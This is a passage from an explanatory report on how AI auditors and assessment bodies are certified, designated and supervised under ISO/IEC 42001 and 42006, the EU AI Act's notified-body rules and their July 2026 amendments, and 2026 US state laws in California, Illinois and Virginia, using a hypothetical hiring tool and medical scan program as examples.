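Additional requirements can close this gap. EA prefers 17021-1 for some procedures that rest entirely on quality assurance, including some for machinery and radio equipment, and in those cases it also requires auditors to have specific product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues consider 17021-1 adequate when combined with this requirement. They also point out that an inspection body, conversely, lacks the competence to assess a quality management system.

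### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

The AI certificate that an employer is most likely to see is for ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The standard requires them to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how their systems may affect people, monitor results and correct problems. The organisation decides which risks to accept and selects controls for the rest. It can limit the certificate to particular products or departments, so an employer should check that it covers the part of the company that makes the CV tool.

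A certificate therefore shows that an accredited outside auditor found a working system for managing AI within those limits. Two providers could hold the same certificate even if one accepts a one-point gap between groups of applicants and the other accepts a five-point gap.

ISO/IEC 42006 supplements 17021-1 with rules for bodies that certify organisations against 42001, and supports their "competence, consistency and reliability", according to the official summary from ISO/IEC (2025). BSI's *Information technology* (2025) explains that the standard sets specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff partly because the market is new. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, names ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as the areas where AI poses particular challenges. An auditor with ten years' experience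 of factory quality systems would need to learn a good deal before questioning a provider about its training data.

ISO/IEC 42006 builds on rules about audit time and impartiality that already apply to every management system certifier. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier must work out how much time each audit needs and may not sell management system consultancy. Many British assurance firms sell remedies for the weaknesses they find, but the consultancy ban would stop a certifier from doing so.

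Audit time is harder to calculate for AI than for long-established management systems, such as those for quality, where certifiers usually start from the number of staff and adjust for complexity. A software company with 40 employees may sell its CV tool to 400 employers, each with its own settings, and process more applications in a week than a large manufacturer receives in ten years. A calculation based on 40 staff would give the auditor only a few days unless she adjusted it heavily.

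### Who holds accreditation so far

In November 2025, ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025) announced that BSI was the first certifier UKAS had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, had also accredited BSI. In March 2026, BSI (2026) added accreditation from ANAB, a North American body, and described itself as the first certifier to hold all three. LRQA, another large certification company, also has UKAS accreditation for 42001.

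All these approvals concern management systems. In the United States, for example, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* sends applicants through ANAB's 17021-1 process and lists 42006 among the standards they must meet. BSI's three accreditations therefore mean that three national bodies consider it competent to audit how companies manage AI. BSI may well be able to test a CV tool too, but the accreditations don't establish that.

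BSI publishes British standards, including the British edition of 42006, and sells certification against 42001. It also belongs, with UKAS, to the consortium that is building the UK's AI assurance profession. None of this is improper in itself, but outside checks on the results are more valuable because the people who write the rules, apply them and approve those who apply them meet so often.

### A certified provider with an unfair tool

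Suppose the provider of the CV tool applies for a 42001 certificate. Its fairness policy requires staff to compare the tool's scores for CVs with and without a career break before each release, and to hold back the release if the average gap exceeds five points. A named manager signs every result. The latest gap is three points.

The certifier's auditor reads the policy and interviews the manager. She samples the records of eight releases and finds a test report and a signature for each. One release had a gap of six points, and staff delayed it until they had narrowed the gap. This is good evidence of a working management system, and she recommends certification. An assessor from the accreditation body witnesses the audit, sees her ask sensible questions and follow up the answers, and has no findings either.

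An employer uses the tool with a cutoff of 85, and at that cutoff it fails the four-fifths test for applicants with a career break. The provider measured average scores but did not check who clears the cutoff. The provider's certificate is still valid, and everyone in the chain has done roughly what the standards require.

A more demanding auditor might have caught the problem. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation is expected to consider how its systems affect people in their intended use, and employers use the scores to decide whom to interview. She could have asked why the provider tests average scores when its customers apply cutoffs, and recorded a failure if the provider had no good answer. But she would have needed to know enough about hiring tools to think of the question. The employer's filter for employment gaps would be even harder to find.

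### The case for auditing processes

The certificate is still worth having, because the tool keeps changing. A provider that issues a new version every three weeks issues about 17 a year, and an outside laboratory that tests the tool once a year examines one of them. If a fault appeared at a random time, the next test would be six months away on average. A provider that tests every release properly could find the fault before any applicant encounters it, and a management system audit can check whether the provider does this.

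Jacobs and colleagues make a stronger version of this argument. Some systems continue to learn after release, and others are so opaque that nobody can predict their behaviour well from a single examination. For these systems, they call an examination of the product alone "inconclusive", because much depends on how the organisation responds when behaviour changes or something unexpected happens. It becomes clear only over time whether a company follows its own procedures and whether a changing system still meets the legal requirements. Jacobs and colleagues therefore want continuing surveillance under operating conditions and a mandatory assessment of both the organisation and the system.

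A certifier could do some of this during its regular visits. It could choose one past release of the CV tool, rerun the provider's own bias test and compare the result with the signed record. It could then repeat the calculation at the cutoffs that customers actually use, where the unequal pass rates would show up. The certifier would need someone who can run and interpret the test, and accreditation under 17021-1 alone doesn't establish that it has such a person.

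## How does the EU designate notified bodies for AI and keep watch over them?

An audit firm can carry out the assessments that EU law requires for some AI systems only if a member state has designated it as a notified body. Accreditation alone is not enough. Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act govern how states designate and supervise these bodies. The EU amended several of these rules in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording together.

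The CV tool doesn't need a notified body, but a program that looks for tumours in chest scans usually does, because it is a medical device. Some biometric systems also need one.

### From application to designation

The European Commission's *Article 28* requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority. The state can have its national accreditation body assess and monitor notified bodies. The officials who decide on a designation must not be the ones who assessed the applicant, and the authority may not sell assessments or consultancy. It must also have enough staff with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law.

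An assessment body applies to the authority in the country where it is established. It describes the procedures it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It also attaches an accreditation certificate "where one exists", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 29*. Accreditation is therefore usual but not legally required, and an applicant without a certificate has to give the authority documents that prove what a certificate would.

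If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it isn't. The applicant may start work as a notified body only if nobody objects in that time. If somebody does, the Commission consults the states involved and the applicant, then decides whether the designation is justified.

The objection period matters because a notified body can work for providers anywhere in the EU. If one country's authority approves a weak body, hospitals in the other 26 countries may use scan programs which that body assessed. But two weeks is hardly enough to find out whether an accreditation body's assessors asked good questions about machine learning, so the other states will mostly have to trust the accreditation certificate.

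### What a notified body must be able to do

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, and it may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. (High-risk is the Act's term for systems that must meet its strictest requirements short of a ban.)

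The body must also have permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI system, the data they use and the Act's requirements. It needs suitable cybersecurity and, normally, liability insurance. Its staff must not disclose what they learn about a provider to anyone except the notifying authority. This protects trade secrets, but also means a hospital can't find out from the assessors what they tested and what they left out.

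Under Article 33, a notified body may hand parts of an assessment to a subcontractor or subsidiary if the provider agrees. It must check that the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, inform the notifying authority and take full responsibility for the work. It must keep the records available for five years after the subcontract ends.

A medical device body that has doctors and engineers but no machine learning specialists could subcontract that work. Article 31 limits subcontracting because the body needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate what outsiders do for it. Suppose a subcontractor tests the scan program on 2,000 images and reports that it finds 94% of tumours. Somebody at the notified body should be able to ask whether the images came from the same hospitals as the training data, because if they did, the program may do worse at other hospitals.

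### Supervision after designation

The notifying authority can demand any relevant document from a notified body, including those the provider submitted. It could therefore get the file on the scan program and check whether the evidence supports the certificate. This would partly recheck the notified body's work without requiring any new legal power.

The Act calls for regular monitoring but doesn't say how often authorities must do it, or set a minimum number of visits or files. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices is stricter, since it requires authorities to audit each notified body on site at least once a year and to review a sample of its assessments. For AI, an accredited body will at least receive surveillance visits from its accreditation body. If a body qualified on documents instead, its monitoring depends on the arrangements its notifying authority described to the Commission.

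Article 36 requires an authority to investigate when it has good reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements or is neglecting its duties. The authority must hear the body's side and, if it finds the doubts justified, restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The body then has ten days to tell the providers concerned.

The authority must also work out which certificates are affected and report to the Commission and the other states within three months. It orders the body to suspend or withdraw any certificate that it should not have issued. The fate of the others depends on what happened to the body:

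| What happens to the body | What happens to its sound certificates |
|---|---|
| It stops work by its own choice | They can stay valid for nine months if another notified body agrees in writing to take over. The new body must complete a full assessment in that time. |
| The authority suspends or restricts its designation | They stay valid if the authority confirms within a month that there is no risk and sets a timetable for putting things right. They can also stay valid if the body issues no new certificates of that kind and it, or a replacement, can look after the existing ones. |
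| The authority withdraws its designation | They stay valid for nine months if the authority in the provider's country confirms that there is no risk and another notified body takes over at once. That authority can extend this in three-month steps, up to 12 months in total. |

These rules let hospitals keep using a good program when its assessor fails, but they depend on another notified body being available. If only two bodies in the EU can assess AI in medical imaging and both are fully booked, withdrawing one designation could force dozens of sound programs off the market. Knowing this, an authority might tolerate poor work that it would otherwise punish. A shortage of notified bodies can therefore weaken supervision as well as slow approvals.

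The Commission provides a check on national authorities. Under Article 37, it investigates when there are reasons to doubt a notified body's competence, and the notifying authority must give it any information it requests. If the Commission finds that the body doesn't meet the requirements, it asks the member state to act. If the state doesn't, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself.

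This is a real power, but it depends on someone having doubts and reporting them. Notified bodies can fail for a long time before that happens. The French maker of faulty breast implants, for example, kept its certificate for years. Hospitals see the scan program's results but not the assessment, and the assessors are bound to secrecy. Other notified bodies may be better placed to notice problems. The Act requires them to cooperate in a group set up by the Commission, though they are also competitors.

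### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and hiring. They will apply from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, to AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the laws in Annex I.

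The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready on time. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards and other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so assessment bodies know when to be ready, but the standards could still be missing by then.

#### A single application

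Many likely candidates are already notified bodies under a product law. The amended Article 28 lets such a body submit one application and undergo one assessment for both the product law and the AI Act, but only if the product law also provides for a joint procedure. The regulation gives the two medical device laws as examples of where the joint procedure could apply. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once for AI.

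Documents from earlier designations may now "support and expedite" the new one. According to the preamble, the level of scrutiny will stay the same. Much of the repeated work can be dropped without harm, such as a second authority's check of the same insurance policy. But a record of competent work on heart valves is weak evidence that a body can assess image recognition.

The authority that handles the product law also handles the joint application, unless the member state chooses another. This avoids delay in countries that have not organised their AI authorities. However, officials who know medical devices or lifts may have to judge whether an applicant understands AI, so the authority and the applicant can both lack knowledge of AI.

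#### Codes that define a body's scope

A new Annex XIV lists 22 codes that describe what a notified body may assess. Eleven refer to product laws, three to biometric systems and eight to types of AI technology. The scan program would fall under AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. If the provider added a language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the notified body would probably also need AIH 0301, which covers generative AI.

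A body that is good at assessing a product may not be able to assess every kind of AI in it, and the technology codes are the best protection against assuming that it can. Applicants must use the codes to state which kinds of AI they understand, which gives the authority specific claims to check. Hospitals and providers can later look up a body's codes.

The codes are still rather coarse. AIH 0203 covers all machine learning that processes text, apart from generative AI, whether it sorts complaints or looks for signs of illness in medical notes. AI agents come under AIH 0401, a code for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes". An agent built on a general-purpose model also seems to fit the generative AI code, so two authorities could classify it differently. The Commission can amend the list as technology changes, but Parliament and the Council have three months to object,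 which can be extended by another three.

#### A temporary power for existing bodies

The most contentious change lets bodies designated under a product law, but not under the AI Act, assess high-risk AI in the products that law covers. This power comes from the amended Article 43, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

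The 2024 text already gave bodies notified under product law such a power, with no deadline for a separate designation. The amendment made the power temporary and left the conditions mostly unchanged. An authority must have assessed the body's independence, integrity and competence, including its AI staff, when it notified the body under the product law.

The new wording lets a body use the assessment behind its existing notification to show that it meets these conditions, but that assessment can be weak evidence of competence in AI. For example, an authority that approved a body in 2019 to examine lifts will have asked about brakes, cables and control circuits. It had little reason to ask whether anyone there could evaluate a camera system that decides when it is safe to close the doors. Strictly, such a body doesn't meet the condition about AI staff. But the article doesn't require a new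 check before the body starts work, so the body may be the only one to decide whether it is competent.

The dates reduce the risk. According to the preamble, the power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. Until then, a lift manufacturer or the provider of the scan program would be asking for an assessment ahead of the deadline. Systems already on the market before August 2028 generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, which should also spread out demand for assessments.

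The dates create another problem, because the article sets a deadline for applying but none for being designated. Suppose a body applies on 28 January 2028 without an accreditation certificate, and the authority needs nine months to assess it. With two months for objections, the body could start in late December, almost five months after the duties begin. The article doesn't specify whether the body could continue its AI work in the meantime, but the 18-month limit in the preamble suggests it could not.

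It is also unclear what would happen to certificates that a body issued under the temporary power if its application later failed. Article 36 covers bodies that lose an AI Act designation, and this body would never have held one.

Biometric systems don't benefit from the temporary power, because no product law covers them as such. Their duties also begin first, in December 2027. If the standards are not ready by then, providers that could otherwise have assessed their own systems will need a notified body. The preamble makes the Commission responsible for assessing systems before they go on sale if its AI Office supervises them and they require a third-party assessment. Other providers that need a third-party assessment will have to use a notified body with the right biometric code.

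### How many bodies are there?

The number of bodies designated under the AI Act by late 2026 is unconfirmed. *Art. 35 AI Act Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the bodies and their activities, which it does in NANDO, its database of notified bodies. Companies that sell compliance services publish conflicting counts, so NANDO is the better source for a provider looking for an assessor.

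The rules on notification have applied since 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026, a survey by artificialintelligenceact.eu found that the choice of national authorities was clear in nine member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. These figures combine notifying authorities, which designate the bodies, with market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, so some of the other 18 countries may have been able to designate bodies. Austria had appointed neither kind of authority.

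*Notification*, from Germany's federal network agency (Bundesnetzagentur), explains that existing notifying authorities will take on AI in their own product sectors unless the government or parliament decides otherwise. The agency already designates bodies for radio equipment and will do so for AI in that equipment. Existing notified bodies can apply to extend their scope to AI. The plan should be quick to carry out, but it splits the judging of AI competence among several authorities, each of which may see only a few applications.

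### Speed against competence

Slow designation has already caused problems for the EU's medical device rules. In 2023 the EU had to extend the transition to its new rules by several years because notified bodies lacked the capacity to recertify existing devices in time. Without the extension, patients could have lost access to devices that worked well. A similar shortage for AI would hurt small providers most, because they are less able to wait a year for an assessment or pay more for an earlier slot.

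Product bodies also know things that an AI specialist may not, such as which error rates are acceptable. In the scan program, a missed tumour matters more than a false alarm, but how much more depends on the disease, the follow-up tests and what the radiologist does with the result. A machine learning expert could measure both error rates correctly without knowing how to weigh them.

The regulation's preamble lists risks that product laws were not written for, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. A body used to physical products may assume that if one unit passes, identical units will too. But the same program for analysing medical scans can perform worse in one hospital than in another because the scanner is older or the patients are different.

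The amendment also made the work harder by adding to Article 43 a compulsory audit of the provider's quality management system for high-risk AI in products. Jacobs and colleagues, who studied the Act before the change, found that many procedures in product law do not require such an audit. A body that has only examined designs and samples will therefore need people who can audit management systems, as well as people who understand AI.

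Starting with the existing bodies therefore makes sense, provided that authorities test their AI skills before renewing their permission. When a body applies for designation, the authority could ask for the files of the AI assessments it has carried out under the temporary power since July 2026, choose one and have a specialist repeat part of it. This would reveal more about the body's AI skills than staff CVs and procedures do. The Commission could encourage this in the guidelines on competence and designation that it was preparing in November 2025.

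Such a check is possible only for products still covered by the AI Act's designation rules, and the July regulation removed machinery from those rules. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028. Bodies that assess AI in machines will then work under that law, without an AI Act designation or the codes in Annex XIV.

The same may happen to medical devices. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned in September that a reform of the medical device laws could remove these products from the AI Act. It repeated its concern about exemptions on 3 December, when the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform. TÜV-Verband has a commercial interest, since its members sell independent assessments. But if medical devices were treated like machinery,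 the body that assesses the scan program would have to prove its knowledge of AI only if the medical device laws required it.

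## How do US states register, designate and require AI auditors?

Three US states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to hire one every year. California is setting up a public register of auditors and a separate state designation for those with expertise in assessing risk. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Six companies have also promised the White House to hire outside auditors. None of these measures works like the EU's system, in which a public authority examines an assessment body before that body may do legally required work.

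### Regulatory markets

The idea behind the Californian and Virginian laws is a few years older. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that legislators lack the specialist knowledge to write good rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to voters. They proposed that governments set the required results and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would give the regulators a reason to find better and cheaper methods.

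For hiring software, the state might require that applicants with a career break get interviews at nearly the same rate as comparable applicants without one. One private regulator could send paired CVs through employers' live installations, while another tracked who got interviews each month. The state wouldn't need to choose between these methods, because it would check a sample of each regulator's clients and withdraw the regulator's licence if too many missed the target. But if the state can't measure the result itself, providers can safely pick the most lenient regulator. Studies of auditors' incentives have examined this problem in other industries.

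California's SB 813 at first encouraged AI developers to have their systems certified but did not require it. An early draft let private bodies certify AI systems and might have protected developers from liability when somebody sued over a certified model, according to *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026), a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, calls these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs).

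By July 2026 the design had changed. *SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a seven-member state commission that would publish a minimum standard for complying with state law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond that minimum. IVOs would check systems against the advanced standard. The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) supported the bill and told the committee that California would set "desired public-interest outcomes" while independent experts verified whether AI systems achieved them.

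Under the law that the governor signed in September, California will decide who counts as an expert assessor. The law creates no commission, sets no safety standard or required results for AI systems, and doesn't oblige companies to hire an assessor. Hadfield and Clark also proposed that the state approve private bodies, but their proposal included targets and required companies to buy the bodies' services.

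### SB 813: a voluntary designation

SB 813, as enacted, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements for IVOs, its criteria for designating them and its procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law sets no date for the first designation.

An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. An auditor of CV tools might explain how many pairs of CVs it would send and how it would choose the employers. The agency then has to judge the plan, which may be the hardest part of its job. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

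At a minimum, the agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system "in operation", has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This stops the provider of the CV tool from paying only for a pass, though the provider could still hire a different IVO the next year.

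The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must take account of six kinds of failure:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

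A wrong audit result could count as evidence of incompetence, but the agency has no easy way to discover one. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and lists changes to its funding, governance and application. It doesn't have to include how many audits the IVO carried out, how many systems failed or what the auditors missed, so an IVO that has passed every client for three years could still submit a complete report. The agency could require more when it writes its criteria for designation, such as access to audit files.

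SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO before developing or using AI in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" and says it takes effect on 1 January. A provider's reasons to pay for an assessment must therefore come from elsewhere, such as customers, insurers or the courts.

The law gives providers only modest help in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a rejected applicant sues the provider of the CV tool, and the provider submits an IVO's favourable report. The court can consider the report, but the applicant can reply that the IVO tested the March version at a cutoff of 60, while the employer used the June version at 85. With a full legal shield, the provider might have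 escaped the claim without anybody asking about the version or the cutoff. Providers have less reason to buy an assessment under the weaker rule, but those that do have more reason to make sure it covers how customers use the tool.

### AB 1405: a register of auditors

California's other law applies to more auditors and has legal force. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" unless they are registered. The register can open on the same day the ban starts, so the agency will need to take applications before then if auditors are to keep working. Earlier drafts set the start date in 2027.

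To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and provides its contact details, any accreditations and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It must also list the California laws it audits against and submit its standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or valid. The agency publishes all this, although auditors can redact trade secrets. An employer could use the register to compare how auditors test hiring tools, which is hard to find out today.

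The law requires an audit team to have the necessary skills among its members, but doesn't tell the agency to check this before issuing a registration number, so registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent. The register must carry a prominent statement that California does not endorse the auditors on it. Auditors must also display their registration number in all advertising, but the law doesn't require the statement there, so some customers will probably mistake the number for a sign of approval.

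The register may be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier draft of the bill. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the register but doesn't require them to cover it, so the state could subsidise small firms.

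#### What registered auditors must do

A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and give the audited company a signed report on the scope, results and any faults, with possible remedies where appropriate. The auditor must also describe the audit's limitations in the report, including anything in scope that it didn't assess and any material gaps in access. If the provider of the CV tool refused the auditor access to a live installation that the audit was supposed to cover, the auditor would have to disclose that. This is probably the most useful rule in the law for anyone who wants to know what an audit tested, but neither the company nor the auditor has to publish the report.

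Auditors can't audit their own work, so a firm that designed the provider's bias controls can't assess those controls. They also can't have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although an ordinary audit fee doesn't count as such an interest.

The employment rules became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier draft would have barred an auditor from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating with the company days after signing a favourable report. The draft would also have stopped an auditor from auditing any company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. Under the enacted law, a firm may not assign anyone who, in that period, worked for the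 audited company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. One argument for the change is that a 12-month ban after every audit would make it harder to recruit auditors, because few people can test advanced AI systems and many of them move between developers and auditors. But a prospective employer can influence an auditor during the audit, months before anyone discusses a job.

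The final text also drops an earlier ban on disclosing confidential information. Auditors and their clients will have to cover this by contract.

#### Complaints and removal

Any individual can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. A violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the state's attorney general, after the auditor has had notice and a reasonable chance to correct the violation or contest the decision.

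The law doesn't provide for routine inspections, so supervision depends on complaints. Most of the people an audit is supposed to protect can't make a useful complaint, because they don't see the audit report. An applicant rejected by the CV tool, for example, will never see it. The auditor's staff are better placed to complain, and the law forbids the auditor to stop them from reporting a suspected violation or to punish them for doing so. Investigators can check a complaint properly because auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, and an investigator can obtain the information reasonably needed to decide whether the auditor broke the law. The agency could use that power to have a specialist repeat part of the disputed audit.

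#### Special treatment for accountants

Licensed accountants and their firms must register too, but they can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of the law's, as long as their reports cover the subjects the law requires. If the agency finds that an accountant has violated the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

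Accountants already have exams, a code of conduct and a board that can discipline them, and duplicating these would achieve little. But the special treatment also covers a firm's other employees when they do work covered by its permit, including data scientists who have never taken an accountancy exam. A complaint that one of them botched a test of the CV tool would go to a board with little experience of such tests. The profession's code does require competence, and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has started to pair its reviews of companies' controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

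### Does a "covered AI audit" reach behaviour?

Both Californian laws define a covered AI audit as one that is necessary for compliance with state law and assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model". Read literally, the word "for" means that the auditor examines what the company has put in place for the AI system, not how the system itself behaves.

An auditor who reads the CV tool's bias policy and checks that staff test each release is doing a covered audit if state law requires those controls. Sending 200 pairs of CVs through an employer's installation may not count, because it measures the tool's scores rather than the controls. New York City's bias audit law, by contrast, requires a calculation from a hiring tool's results.

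The definition doesn't forbid behavioural tests. Running the tool and looking at the scores is about the best way to check whether a bias control works, and a court or the agency could treat this as part of assessing the control. The word "systems" might also cover technical safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, which an auditor would naturally test by trying to get past them. But an auditor could complete a covered audit without running anything.

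The enacted definition in SB 813 covers only internal controls, but earlier versions of the bill went further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a draft in which a covered audit could verify whether "the AI system or model" complied with state law. The committee's amendments would have defined the minimum standard in terms of both internal controls and the system's "operational effectiveness".

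When the agency designates an IVO, SB 813 still requires it to consider whether the IVO can assess a system in operation, although California's definition of an audit doesn't cover such assessments. An IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to qualify, which suggests that the legislature expected some IVOs to do other work, such as testing for risks. It is unclear whether those IVOs would also have to register under AB 1405. The agency can clarify this in the regulations that AB 1405 allows it to adopt.

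Researchers, journalists and ordinary users often find faults by testing systems from outside, as Twitter users did with the site's photo cropping. A ban on all unregistered AI audits could have stopped some of this work, so the narrow definition has a clear advantage. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes AB 1405 as such a ban, but the enacted ban applies only to covered audits.

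### Illinois: compulsory audits without approved auditors

Illinois instead began by requiring independent audits. SB 315 made it the first state to require them of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

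The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The provider of the CV tool is almost certainly too small to be covered. Covered developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the act defines as foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. From January 2028, developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow the framework and the act's other transparency rules.

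The developer chooses the auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit provisions don't create a list of approved auditors or a way to disqualify a bad one. They also don't expressly bar auditors from assessing controls they helped to design, which California would prohibit, though auditors must disclose their conflicts of interest.

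Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test each new model's ability to help build a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 40. The latest model scored 30. An auditor can check that staff ran the test, recorded the score and applied the threshold. The law firm Cooley's analysis, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

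It would be harder for an auditor to establish whether 40 is a sensible threshold and whether the score of 30 is right. The developer chooses the threshold, and the act requires only that the framework describe how it does so, so a developer with a threshold of 60 could pass the same audit. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the auditor a reason to check the score. But the developer must give access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, which clearly includes documents but may or may not include a running model. The developer can also insist that auditors work on its premises and can restrict their notes.

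Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so a careful reader should be able to tell whether anybody tested the model. The Illinois emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, which may not be enough for the state to repeat a disputed test. Another clause exempts unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected them to obtain some.

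### Virginia and the federal draft

Virginia has taken a first step towards licensing IVOs. According to the Transparency Coalition, which supports such laws, HB 797 directs the legislature's technology commission to study the issue and recommend a bill under which a new or existing state agency would license them. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, but the study does not commit the state to licensing. Licensing could include a check of competence, which California's register lacks.

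A federal draft comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's original proposal. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license IVOs, review their audit results and discipline those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted materials, staff and records. The draft combines Illinois's requirement to hire an auditor with the licensing that Virginia is studying.

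### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord's voluntary commitments, companies are to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings.

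Desai (2026) correctly points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and one of them could hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

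The first auditors will start work before California's and Illinois's rules take effect. In early December, AI companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, so a company may choose its auditor a month before it settles the standards to audit against. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. California's criteria for IVOs aren't due until 2028, when Illinois's compulsory audits also begin. By then the companies will have working relationships with the auditors they chose under the accord, and may well keep using them.

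| Measure | Must anyone hire an auditor? | Who may audit | What the auditor examines | What others can see | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Anyone permitted by other laws; the state designates some experts as IVOs | Risks of systems in operation, though the legal definition of an audit covers controls | IVOs' annual reports on methods and funding, without audit results | Criteria due by January 2028 |
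| California AB 1405 | No | Registered auditors only, for covered audits | Internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | Auditors' details and procedures, but not their audit reports | Register and ban by January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework and the act's transparency rules | A summary and a redacted report | Audits from January 2028 |
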